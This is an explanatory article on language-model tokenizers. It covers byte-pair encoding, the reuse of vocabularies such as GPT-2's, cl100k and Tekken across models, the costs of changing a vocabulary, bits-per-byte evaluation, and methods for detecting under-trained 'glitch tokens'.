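# Tokenizer reuse across language models: effects on capability and evaluation

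## What does a tokenizer do, and what does it fix before training starts?

A tokenizer is a program that converts text into a sequence of units called tokens, and converts tokens back into text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, read and write tokens rather than letters or words. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single byte or a run of spaces. Every token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which developers choose before they train the model. They cannot easily change it afterwards, because what the model learns is tied to the tokens on that list.

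Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of building one. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, notes that Meta's OPT models use the tokenizer OpenAI made for GPT-2 in 2019, and that MosaicML's MPT-7B-8k uses the one from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. These developers also take over a vocabulary that someone else fitted to other text. How much this affects what the model can do, and how it can be compared with other models, depends on how the tokenizer works.

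### From text to vectors

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and most Chinese characters three. The tokenizer groups these bytes into longer pieces.

Most tokenizers start with pretokenization, which cuts the text into chunks according to set rules. GPT-2's rules cut at whitespace and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet. No token can cross a chunk boundary, so under rules like these "New York" can never become a single token, however common it is. GPT-2's rules also split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, allow it to become one token. Rules for digits vary too, which affects how well models do arithmetic. A few recent designs, such as SuperBPE, allow tokens that span several words.

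Within each chunk, the tokenizer then finds entries from its vocabulary and replaces each with its number. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), the paper that introduced Google's widely used tokenizer library, gives an example with a vocabulary of 1,000 entries. "Hello world." becomes five pieces: "He", "ll", "o", "world" and the full stop, with the space stored as part of "world". The model receives these as 151, 88, 21, 887 and 6. Decoding uses the same vocabulary to turn the numbers back into text.

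The model uses each number only to pick a row from its embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every vocabulary entry. The network computes with those vectors and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from that distribution. The tokenizer's splits matter because they determine which vectors the model uses. If the tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it knows about "dog", but if "dogs" has its own entry, the model has to learn a separate vector that begins training with no connection to the one for "dog".

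### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation systems, which at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside them. The algorithm counts every adjacent pair of units in the tokenizer-training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into one new unit, and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer asked for.

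The demonstration code in that paper uses a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word is a chunk, so no merge crosses from one word to the next. Leaving out the end-of-word marker that the original code adds, the first four merges go like this:

| Merge | Pair | Count | low (×5) | lower (×2) | newest (×6) | widest (×3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
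| start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

At the start, "e + s" and "s + t" tie at nine occurrences, and the code merges the pair it found first. It recounts the pairs after each merge, which can change which pair is merged next. "w + e" starts with eight occurrences and looks next in line, but the first merge uses the second "e" in "newest", so the count for "w + e" falls to two.

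The result is a vocabulary (the starting units plus "es", "est", "lo" and "low") and an ordered list of merges. If the starting units are the 256 byte values, as in most tokenizers today, the vocabulary has 260 entries. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the corpus, but the tokenizer encodes its six bytes as two tokens, "low" and "est".

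The word "return" is very common in program code. Its adjacent letter pairs are "re", "et", "tu", "ur" and "rn". None of them is on the merge list, so the word stays in six pieces. The model can still read and write it, but "return" takes three times as many tokens as "lowest", which is the same length.

A different corpus reverses this. Suppose "return" appeared ten times alongside the other four words. Each of its pairs would then occur ten times, more than the nine of "e + s", so all four merges would go to "return". It would shrink to two tokens, and "lowest" would stay in six pieces. Real vocabularies have room for tens of thousands of merges, but that number is still limited, so the mixture of text in the corpus determines which words are merged into fewer tokens.

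WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT, also merges pairs, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text rather than the most frequent pair. Unigram starts with a large list of candidate pieces and drops those whose removal lowers the likelihood least. A pure byte tokenizer learns nothing, because its vocabulary is just the 256 byte values, but its sequences are about four times as long, by the estimate of Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Byte Language Models*. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that using bytes moves the design problem more than it removes it, because the network must then learn words and word parts itself.

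### Byte fallback, normalization and vocabulary size

A tokenizer will eventually have to encode a character that its training corpus lacked. Sennrich and colleagues built their vocabulary from characters rather than bytes, so such a character had no entry. The usual remedy is byte fallback, in which the vocabulary includes all 256 byte values and the tokenizer encodes any character without an entry as its bytes. A rare Chinese character may then take three tokens instead of one, but it is encoded without being lost. Of the fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite*, only two can lose a character that has no entry. The tokenizer of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, replaces it with a single "unknown" marker, and TokenMonster, an independent design, skips it. Such losses can be serious. The tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for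 many programming languages.

Some tokenizers also normalize text, rewriting it into a standard form, before they split it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "é" to be written either as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on screen but have different bytes. The normalization form NFC joins the parts, and NFD separates them. A third form, NFKC, also replaces some characters with plainer equivalents. For example, it turns "x²" into "x2", and decoding can't recover the original. SentencePiece applies NFKC by default and guarantees to reproduce only the normalized text. According to *MoTo* (2026), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, NFKC also erases meaningful distinctions between characters in Arabic, Farsi and Japanese.

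Ten of the fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite*, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, apply no normalization. This keeps the text intact, but the vocabulary may then hold two entries that look identical, and the model must learn a separate vector for each.

The tokenizer also fixes the size of the vocabulary. *How Much is Enough?* (2025), a study of tokenizer training, gives 32,000 to 128,000 entries as the usual range, though GPT-4o's vocabulary has 200,000 and Gemma 2's about 256,000. A larger vocabulary includes more of the rarer words as whole entries, so it splits a text into fewer tokens, which reduces computation. Multilingual models tend to need larger vocabularies. For example, Google used 32,000 entries for T5 and 256,000 for its multilingual successor, mT5.

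A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table. At 2,048 numbers per vector, 50,000 entries take about 100 million parameters and 250,000 take about 500 million, and many models keep a second table of the same size for their output. These additions are large relative to a small model. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a set of models that share one 24-layer network but use different tokenizers, with parameter counts from 0.98 billion to 1.60 billion.

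### Two corpora

A language model trained from scratch is built from two bodies of text. The vocabulary comes from the tokenizer-training corpus, and the model learns from the pretraining corpus, which is usually far larger. The two corpora do not have to be similar.

The corpus used to train a tokenizer can be fairly small. *How Much is Enough?* compared tokenizers trained on between 1 and 900 gigabytes of text and found that adding data eventually brought little or no improvement. The corpus's mix of languages and code matters, as the example of "return" suggests, but developers rarely publish it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the mix from the tokenizer alone, using the fact that BPE merges the most frequent pair at each step. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for instance, merged a semicolon with a line break at step 52, a sure sign of a good deal of code. Each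 merge yields a set of inequalities about the mix, and an optimizer finds the mix that violates them least.

In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the method's typical error was around 0.02 percentage points per language, compared with roughly 20 for random guessing. For commercial tokenizers, nobody outside the companies can check the estimates, and their accuracy depends on how closely the sample texts resemble the actual training text. The estimates are that GPT-2's vocabulary came from text that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's from text that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's from text that was 39% non-English.

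These figures describe the tokenizers' training data, so the second doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 itself trained on 63% code. The data behind a tokenizer and its model can differ widely, as in Llama 3. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's. Meta added another 27,744, which Hayase and colleagues trace to a mixture with 48% non-English text. Most of the vocabulary therefore reflects a corpus that another company assembled for a different model.

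*TokSuite* deliberately includes a starker case. Altıntaş and colleagues trained all fourteen models on a mixture that was 40% English, with the rest split evenly between Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. One model used GPT-2's tokenizer, so it was trained on mostly non-English text with a vocabulary learned almost entirely from English. A vocabulary mismatch occurs when the tokenizer's training corpus differs so much from the model's that the vocabulary suits the model's text badly.

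### Tokens per byte, loss and bits per byte

The simplest measure of fit is tokens per byte, the number of tokens a tokenizer needs for a text divided by the text's length in bytes. The toy corpus above has 79 bytes and takes 47 tokens after four merges, or 0.59 tokens per byte. The word "return" has a ratio of 1.0, the highest possible value for this kind of tokenizer.

Measuring the model takes a little more. Before each token of a test text, the model has assigned a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. The per-token loss is the average over the text. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token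 loss. Bits per byte (BPB) takes the total loss in bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the text:

BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (per-token loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

Suppose a tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, or 0.25 tokens per byte, and the model's average loss is 2.0 nats per token. Its perplexity is e², or about 7.4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257. The loss of 2.0 nats is about 2.89 bits per token, and multiplying by 0.25 tokens per byte gives 0.72 bits per byte.

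BPB also measures compression. The total loss here is 500 nats, or about 721 bits, so an ideal compressor using the model's predictions could store the 1,000-byte text in roughly 90 bytes.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), a paper on models that work directly on bytes, points out that perplexity makes sense only for a fixed tokenizer because it measures uncertainty per token. Like many others, the paper reports bits per byte (BPB) instead and calls it independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that description.

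## Why do developers reuse an existing tokenizer?

Developers have reused tokenizers since at least 2019, when Facebook's RoBERTa adopted OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. Some copy the vocabulary unchanged and train a new model from scratch. Some copy it and then add or remove entries. Others continue training an existing model, which comes with its tokenizer as well as its weights, the numbers it has learned. Replacing the tokenizer puts earlier training at risk only in this last case.

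### Who uses whose tokenizer

*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) lists the models that use each of six common tokenizers, but some entries need correction. It puts Mistral 7B with the models that use Llama's tokenizer. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) reports that Llama 2's tokenizer produced 24.1 billion tokens from a sample of web text and Mistral's produced 23.3 billion from the same sample, so their vocabularies must differ, although both have 32,000 entries. The list also puts OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with the models that use GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that Ai2 had modified that tokenizer by adding markers that stand in for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses.

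Borrowing is still common among large models. Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Swiss model Apertus all use Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral AI, so they have identical token counts in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a comparison of models across European languages. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), the tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models has the same structure as o200k, GPT-4o's tokenizer. Companies also reuse their own tokenizers across releases. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the tokenizers of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 gave identical token numbers for all 1,000 test texts, as did those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

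Many of the altered copies start from cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has about 100,000 entries. Meta extended it for Llama 3, Ai2 added its masking markers to it for OLMo 2, and Stability AI modified it slightly for StableLM 2, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) records. The developers of MNN-Pocket, a model for small devices, cut Qwen3's vocabulary from about 151,000 entries to 64,000, keeping those most frequent in their own corpus. The RWKV project merged the vocabularies of five tokenizers, including GPT-2's, cl100k and Llama 2's, into one of 65,536 entries for the models in *Eagle and Finch* (2024).

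| Vocabulary | Copied unchanged by | Copied and changed by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | RoBERTa, Megatron, GPT-3, OPT | |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Pythia, DCLM, MPT-7B-8k | OLMo 1 |
| Llama | Llama 2, OpenELM, Phi-3-mini | |
| cl100k | | Llama 3, OLMo 2, StableLM 2 |
| o200k | gpt-oss | |
| Tekken | Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Apertus |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | MNN-Pocket |

Developers who build on a finished model mostly want its weights, and they inherit its tokenizer even if they might not have chosen it otherwise. NVIDIA started *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) from Mistral's Ministral 3 base models "to speed up pretraining" and then trained for another 1.3 trillion tokens. The models in *SambaLingo* (2024) keep Llama 2's weights and add 25,000 tokens for each new language, because Llama 2's vocabulary centres on English.

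### What copying saves

Lotz and colleagues observe that developers rarely document why they reused a tokenizer, which gives the impression that they tested little. They attribute the reuse to the cost of designing and evaluating a new one. Learning a vocabulary takes fairly little computing, but comparing it with alternatives takes more. Lotz and colleagues compared six tokenizers by training a 2.7-billion-parameter model with each, which took about 11,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Comparing existing tokenizers this way takes as much computing as comparing new ones, so reuse saves that computing only if the developer skips the comparison and trusts a tokenizer that another company designed for different text.

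To choose a vocabulary size for its model Trinity Large, the American company Arcee trained one 200,000-entry vocabulary and cut it down to get smaller versions, which took less work than training each size separately. BPE learns its merges in a fixed order, so the first 131,000 entries are the same ones that a smaller run would have produced. Arcee compared the versions by their token counts and the losses of small models, and kept the full 200,000, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

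The Apertus team did document its choice of tokenizer in *Apertus* (2025). It compared four existing tokenizers on text in 55 languages, using intrinsic metrics, which don't require training a model. Mistral's and Gemma 2's needed similar numbers of tokens, but the team chose Mistral's because its token counts were more even across languages and its vocabulary was half the size. These are good reasons to prefer Mistral's tokenizer to Gemma's, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether to reuse a tokenizer at all, because none of the four was trained on Apertus's own corpus, which covers 1,811 languages.

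Ai2 switched OLMo from GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer to cl100k, whose licence allows reuse, to get a larger vocabulary. Before switching, it trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with each tokenizer. With cl100k, the average score on its benchmark suite rose from 59.8 to 60.6, and the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 34.8 to 35.2. Differences this small could be due to chance. Ai2 expected the larger vocabulary to help more in bigger models, so its decision relied partly on other people's research.

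The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives a different reason: cutting down Qwen3's tokenizer avoids the "instability" of training a new one. Not all developers share this worry. NVIDIA, for example, trained its own tokenizer for Nemotron-4 on a sample of the model's pretraining corpus, according to the *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024).

### Software, old data and comparisons

An existing tokenizer is easy to get and works immediately. Companies that charge by the token have published their tokenizers so that customers can check the count, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Fast code already exists for the common ones. *Peek2* (2026), which describes a pretokenizer for small devices, starts from cl100k's splitting rules and lists Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the models that adopted them. But the availability of fast code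 is mainly a reason to reuse the algorithm and the rules. Standard libraries run any BPE vocabulary, so a developer can keep the software and still learn new merges.

Old data can constrain a developer more than old software. Some of Ai2's earlier training text contained markers for masked phone numbers and addresses. When Ai2 switched to cl100k, it added those markers to the new vocabulary so that the tokenizer would not split them.

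Researchers also like to compare a new model's per-token loss with an earlier one's, which requires a shared tokenizer. The Apertus team tested its training recipe this way by replaying the data from the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training. At one billion parameters, it reached a loss of about 2.75, compared with 2.84 for OLMo 2. Apertus itself went on to use Tekken, so a developer can borrow a tokenizer for such a comparison without using it in the final model.

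### Distillation and speculative decoding

There are two techniques for which a shared vocabulary is close to a technical requirement. One is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In its token-level form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to many possible next tokens. NVIDIA used this method for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as it describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). At each position in a trillion tokens of text, it took the teacher's 128 likeliest tokens and put the remaining probability into one extra entry. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the main loss at each position is

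loss = 0.9 × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) + 0.1 × (−ln q_next)

The sum runs over the 128 tokens and the extra entry, and q_next is the student's probability for the token that actually came next. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the same entry at the same point in the text. If the teacher's tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low" and "est" and the student's splits it into six letters, the student has no probability to compare with the teacher's probability for "est".

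A different vocabulary rules out only one kind of distillation, because a student can also learn from text that another model has written. To improve the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super in Indian languages, NVIDIA also added translations written by Google's Gemma 4, which has its own tokenizer.

The second technique is speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens ahead. The large model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. In the standard method, it accepts a drafted token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger, where p is its own probability for that token and q is the drafter's. Here too, both numbers must refer to the same vocabulary entry. Nemotron 3.5 Super has a built-in drafter, and extra training raised the average accepted run from 4.29 tokens to 4.72.

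Distillation and speculative decoding are good reasons for a developer to use one vocabulary across its own large and small models. They justify borrowing another company's vocabulary only if the developer plans to distil from that company's models or use them as drafters. Neither the Apertus team nor Ai2 gives this as a reason for its choice.

### The case against reuse

Alqahtani and colleagues make the main argument against copying a tokenizer without checking it. They point out that training or adapting a tokenizer is a one-time expense, while a poor one adds tokens to every query for as long as the model is in use.

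In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Gnani.AI report that NVIDIA's original tokenizer averaged 3.55 tokens per word across eight Indian languages. After they added 32,000 entries, the average fell to 2.18, so a 1,000-word document takes about 2,180 tokens instead of 3,550. They did not measure the effect on speed, and each token takes slightly more computation to produce with the larger vocabulary.

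How many extra tokens a reused tokenizer needs depends heavily on the text. EleutherAI trained a new tokenizer for GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, the model's training data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the new tokenizer needed about 10% fewer tokens than GPT-2's on the Pile, with the clearest reductions on the parts that contain a lot of code. On C4, a collection of ordinary English web pages, the two needed about the same number, so a developer training mainly on English prose would have lost very little by reusing GPT-2's.

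A shorter encoding does not always give a better model. Arcee needed about 29% fewer tokens for English with SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words, but it saw no matching improvement in its small test models and went back to ordinary BPE.

In a position paper without new experiments, Alqahtani and colleagues call reuse a reasonable default where compatibility, distillation or engineering time matters most. They object to developers who never check whether the tokenizer fits, and they want reuse treated as "a default hypothesis to be tested".

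### What changing a tokenizer costs

Developers usually say they reuse a tokenizer because a new vocabulary has drawbacks and risks. Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, faced these problems when it moved from its LFM2 models to LFM2.5. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company had built LFM2's 65,000-entry vocabulary for English, code and seven other languages. It later wanted to serve users of languages such as Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai, whose text that vocabulary split into many small pieces. Liquid AI had already trained the model on 35 trillion tokens and did not want to discard that training, so it extended the vocabulary to 128,000 entries and kept the weights.

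The model's average benchmark score fell by 5.8 points when the company put in the new vocabulary. The company then trained only the vectors of the new entries on 600 billion tokens, which recovered 4.8 of those points, before training the whole model on 400 billion more. It used two stages because training everything at once had damaged parts of the model that already worked. The retrained model matched or exceeded the old one on average, and it needed 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4 times fewer for Thai. The extra trillion tokens of training were about 3% of what the model had already been trained on. That is modest for a company planning to serve these languages for years, but it brings no benefit for English or code, where token counts stayed the same.

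Gnani.AI had less success. Its model gained 12.9 points on MILU, a benchmark of Indian languages, but lost 3.4 on MMLU in English and 9.4 on a harder version of that test. Benki and colleagues did not give the same extra training to a copy with the old tokenizer, so their results don't show how much of either change came from the vocabulary. They also describe a bug in which a routine training setting slowly shifted the vectors of the old entries, which were supposed to stay fixed. English scores fell almost to the level of guessing, but the bug would be easy to miss because the training loss looked normal.

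Carelessly added tokens can also go unused. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens from a separately trained tokenizer to Llama 3's vocabulary, but Llama 3's merge rules could never produce 4.5% to 7% of them. Replacing the whole vocabulary is even harder. In *TokAlign++* (2026), a Llama 3 model that switched to Gemma's tokenizer recovered about 96% of its original performance on average.

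These drawbacks are a strong reason for caution with a trained model, but a much weaker one before pretraining, when there are no weights to damage and the developer only has to design and test the vocabulary. By contrast, Alqahtani and colleagues' argument is strongest for a developer about to train from scratch and weaker for one who would have to repair a finished model. The choice of tokenizer matters little in English-only work, since Lotz and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on English tasks.

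### New generations, new vocabularies

Several companies have waited for a new generation of models before changing their tokenizers. OpenAI kept GPT-2's for GPT-3, introduced cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and moved to o200k with GPT-4o in May 2024, doubling the vocabulary to 200,000 entries. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the emphasis in the tokenizer's training data moved from code to languages other than English, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to handle those languages better.

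Mistral's early models handled five European languages. To support more, it built a new tokenizer, Tekken, for Mistral NeMo, a 2024 model it described as one for "global, multilingual applications." Hayase and colleagues estimate that 46.6% of Tekken's training text was not English. Apertus and Nemotron 3 Ultra now use Tekken too, which saved their developers the work of building a multilingual tokenizer.

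A new tokenizer doesn't always encode text in fewer tokens. *Language Equality has a Price* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models did.

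## What goes wrong when the vocabulary does not match the new corpus?

Lotz and colleagues describe a broad consensus that a language model and its tokenizer should learn from the same kind of text, but developers who borrow a vocabulary usually don't follow this. Some strings that are common in the new corpus then have no token of their own, while entries that suited the old corpus go unused. A few characters may have no encoding at all, and some unused entries make the model malfunction when they appear in a prompt.

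### Common strings that break into pieces

BPE builds its vocabulary by merging character sequences that are frequent in the tokenizer's training corpus. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained English tokenizers on about 1.5 billion words from each of several sources. The tokenizer trained on Twitter posts has a single token for "lmao" but splits "precursor" into "prec", "urs" and "or". The tokenizers trained on Wikipedia and on PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, keep "precursor" whole and split "lmao" into three tokens.

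Extra pieces use up the model's context, the number of tokens it can process at once. At 0.25 tokens per byte, a context of 8,192 tokens holds about 33,000 bytes of text, and at 0.5 it holds half as much. Extra pieces also reduce the amount of text covered by a fixed training budget. With one trillion tokens, the model trains on 4 terabytes of text at 0.25 tokens per byte and 2 terabytes at 0.5. A developer can fix the amount of text instead, but then has to train on twice as many tokens at the higher rate.

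A vocabulary built from one general English corpus covers most of the text in another. The words that get split into several tokens are mostly names, slang and technical terms. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained tokenizers on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With a vocabulary of only 24,000 entries, more than 95% of the 2,500 most common words had their own token, and those 2,500 words made up about 74% of the text. In OpenWebText, a less carefully filtered collection, the 2,500 most common words made up 75.5% of the text, and nearly three quarters of them were also on the FineWeb-Edu list. Text in another language, or program code, shares far fewer of these words.

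Shorter tokens sometimes help with misspelled text. When Wegmann and colleagues added typos to the questions in one set of tests, a tokenizer with only 500 entries scored 71.6, against 68.4 for one with 32,000. A typo changes one or two short tokens and leaves the rest of the word as it was. On the same questions without typos, the smaller vocabulary scored lower, 78.5 against 81.7.

### Entries that the new text rarely uses

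Every vocabulary entry takes up a row in the embedding table, even if the model never needs it. Lotz and colleagues trained models on mostly English web text with the tokenizer of Aya 23, whose 256,000 entries cover 23 languages, and with GPT-2's 50,000 entries. Their small model had 566 million parameters with Aya's vocabulary and 356 million with GPT-2's, and training took 490 GPU hours instead of 210. The larger model took 2,120 hours instead of 1,650. The Aya versions were no worse at summarizing English news, but they wasted computing and memory, proportionally more in the small model.

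BPE leaves a few unused entries even when the two corpora match. In the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", every "es" is followed by "t". Once BPE merges "es" with "t", the tokenizer never produces "es" from that corpus again, but the entry stays in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has leftovers of this kind, such as " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username " TheNitromeFan".

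Developers can make more entries unusable by changing the rules applied with a borrowed vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp*, a 2024 study by Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere, reports that Stability AI reused cl100k for StableLM 2 but split all numbers into single digits, so the tokenizer could no longer produce the entries for longer numbers. OLMo's tokenizer cannot produce more than 200 of its entries for mixtures of spaces and line breaks, although many of them seem to have occurred in training. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

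Vocabulary entries that occur only occasionally cause a subtler problem. Chung and Kim trained the same network, with 85 million parameters outside the embedding table, on the same text with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 entries. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and measured the loss on whole words, summing the losses on the pieces when a tokenizer had split a word. Going from the smallest to the largest vocabulary lowered the average loss on the 2,500 most common words by about 0.1 nats, but raised it on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. That is worse than the 12.2 nats the model would get on a one-token word by giving equal probability to all 196,000 entries.

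The overall loss still improved, from 3.179 to 3.136, because common words account for nearly three quarters of the total. A model with 450 million parameters showed the same pattern. Chung and Kim fitted the tokenizer and the model to the same corpus, so their experiment measures the harm from a large vocabulary rather than from a mismatch. A mismatch should put more entries in the rare group, and a developer who watches only the average loss could easily overlook it.

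Whether that matters depends on the text the model will process. Chung and Kim found that common words also make up 72% to 78% of several standard English benchmarks, and that accuracy on those benchmarks rose with vocabulary size. They acknowledge an earlier finding that uneven token frequencies hurt machine translation. They suggest this happens because the source and target languages share few common words, and because a few mistranslated rare words can lower the score sharply.

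### Text that the vocabulary cannot encode

Byte fallback prevents losses like T5's missing curly braces only if the vocabulary includes every byte. Land and Bartolo found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open model for code, lacks the byte 0xF1, and that the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-document marker. In valid UTF-8, that byte appears only at the start of characters in a range that Unicode has not assigned, so ordinary text never contains it. A damaged or binary file might contain it, and the model would then receive an end-of-document marker in the middle of its input.

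A tokenizer can also encode a character that the model has never learned. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the tab and the carriage return, which appear in many files, but neither seems to have been in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text but did not clean users' input in the same way. A developer who copies only the vocabulary avoids this problem, since the new model can learn those characters from its own corpus.

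### Under-trained tokens

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that made OpenAI's models respond bizarrely. Others soon found more of these "glitch tokens". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Simon Willison describes how GPT-4, when told to repeat " davidjl", treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token and may come from the name of a Reddit user, davidjl123, who wrote 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. A name that appears that often gets its own token. If the pretraining corpus then leaves out the forum, the model has a token for the name but no text to learn it from.

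This happens because training corrects a token's vector in the input embedding table only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its vector stays near its small random starting value. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step and can pull an unused vector towards zero.

The output table behaves differently. At each position, the network produces a vector h and scores every entry by comparing its output vector with h. The gradient of the loss for the output vector of entry i is

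(pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the entry, and yᵢ is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it did not. For an entry that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every update moves its vector slightly away from h. All the unused entries receive similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction.

Land and Bartolo detect under-trained tokens from these traces. Where a model has separate input and output tables, they look for the shortest input vectors. Where it uses one table for both, they average the output vectors of entries known to be unused, call the result u, and compute for every other entry E

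distance = 1 − (E · u) ÷ (|E| × |u|)

In "Fishing for Magikarp", a distance near 0 means that a vocabulary entry's vector points the same way as those of unused entries. The paper then tests the 2% of entries that look most suspicious, using repetitive prompts that would lead the model to produce any normal token. It confirms that an entry is undertrained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

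Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and the vectors closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Prompting the model with nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 entries, of which the 2% shortcut had found 175. The prompting step is needed because vector length alone is unreliable. A reader of *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post about OpenAI's open weights, objected that many factors affect the length and that the inference assumes weight decay and separate input and output tables. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so they had to use its output vectors instead.

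Their results show what reuse does, because several models share a vocabulary but not a pretraining corpus:

| Vocabulary | Model | Pretraining corpus | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | different | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | different | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-NeoX-20B | same as the tokenizer's | 10 of 993 |
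| GPT-NeoX-20B | Pythia 6.7B | same as the tokenizer's | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 of 993 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed entries for GPT-J and Phi-2, but not for GPT-2. Pythia and OLMo are about the same size, so size cannot explain the gap between them, although OLMo's trouble with spaces and line breaks may account for part of it. Size clearly matters in other families. With the same vocabulary, Google's Gemma had 3,161 confirmed entries at two billion parameters and 800 at seven billion.

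Extending a large borrowed vocabulary can also leave many entries under-trained. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which added about 50,000 entries to cl100k, had 2,450 confirmed under-trained entries. That was 83% of the entries tested, so the 2% cutoff for testing probably excluded many more. These entries waste few parameters, since at 5,000 numbers per vector they take up about 12 million in each table, out of 32 billion in the model. The more serious problems are that their places in the vocabulary could have gone to useful strings, and that attackers can use them to push a model into behaviour its developer never trained.

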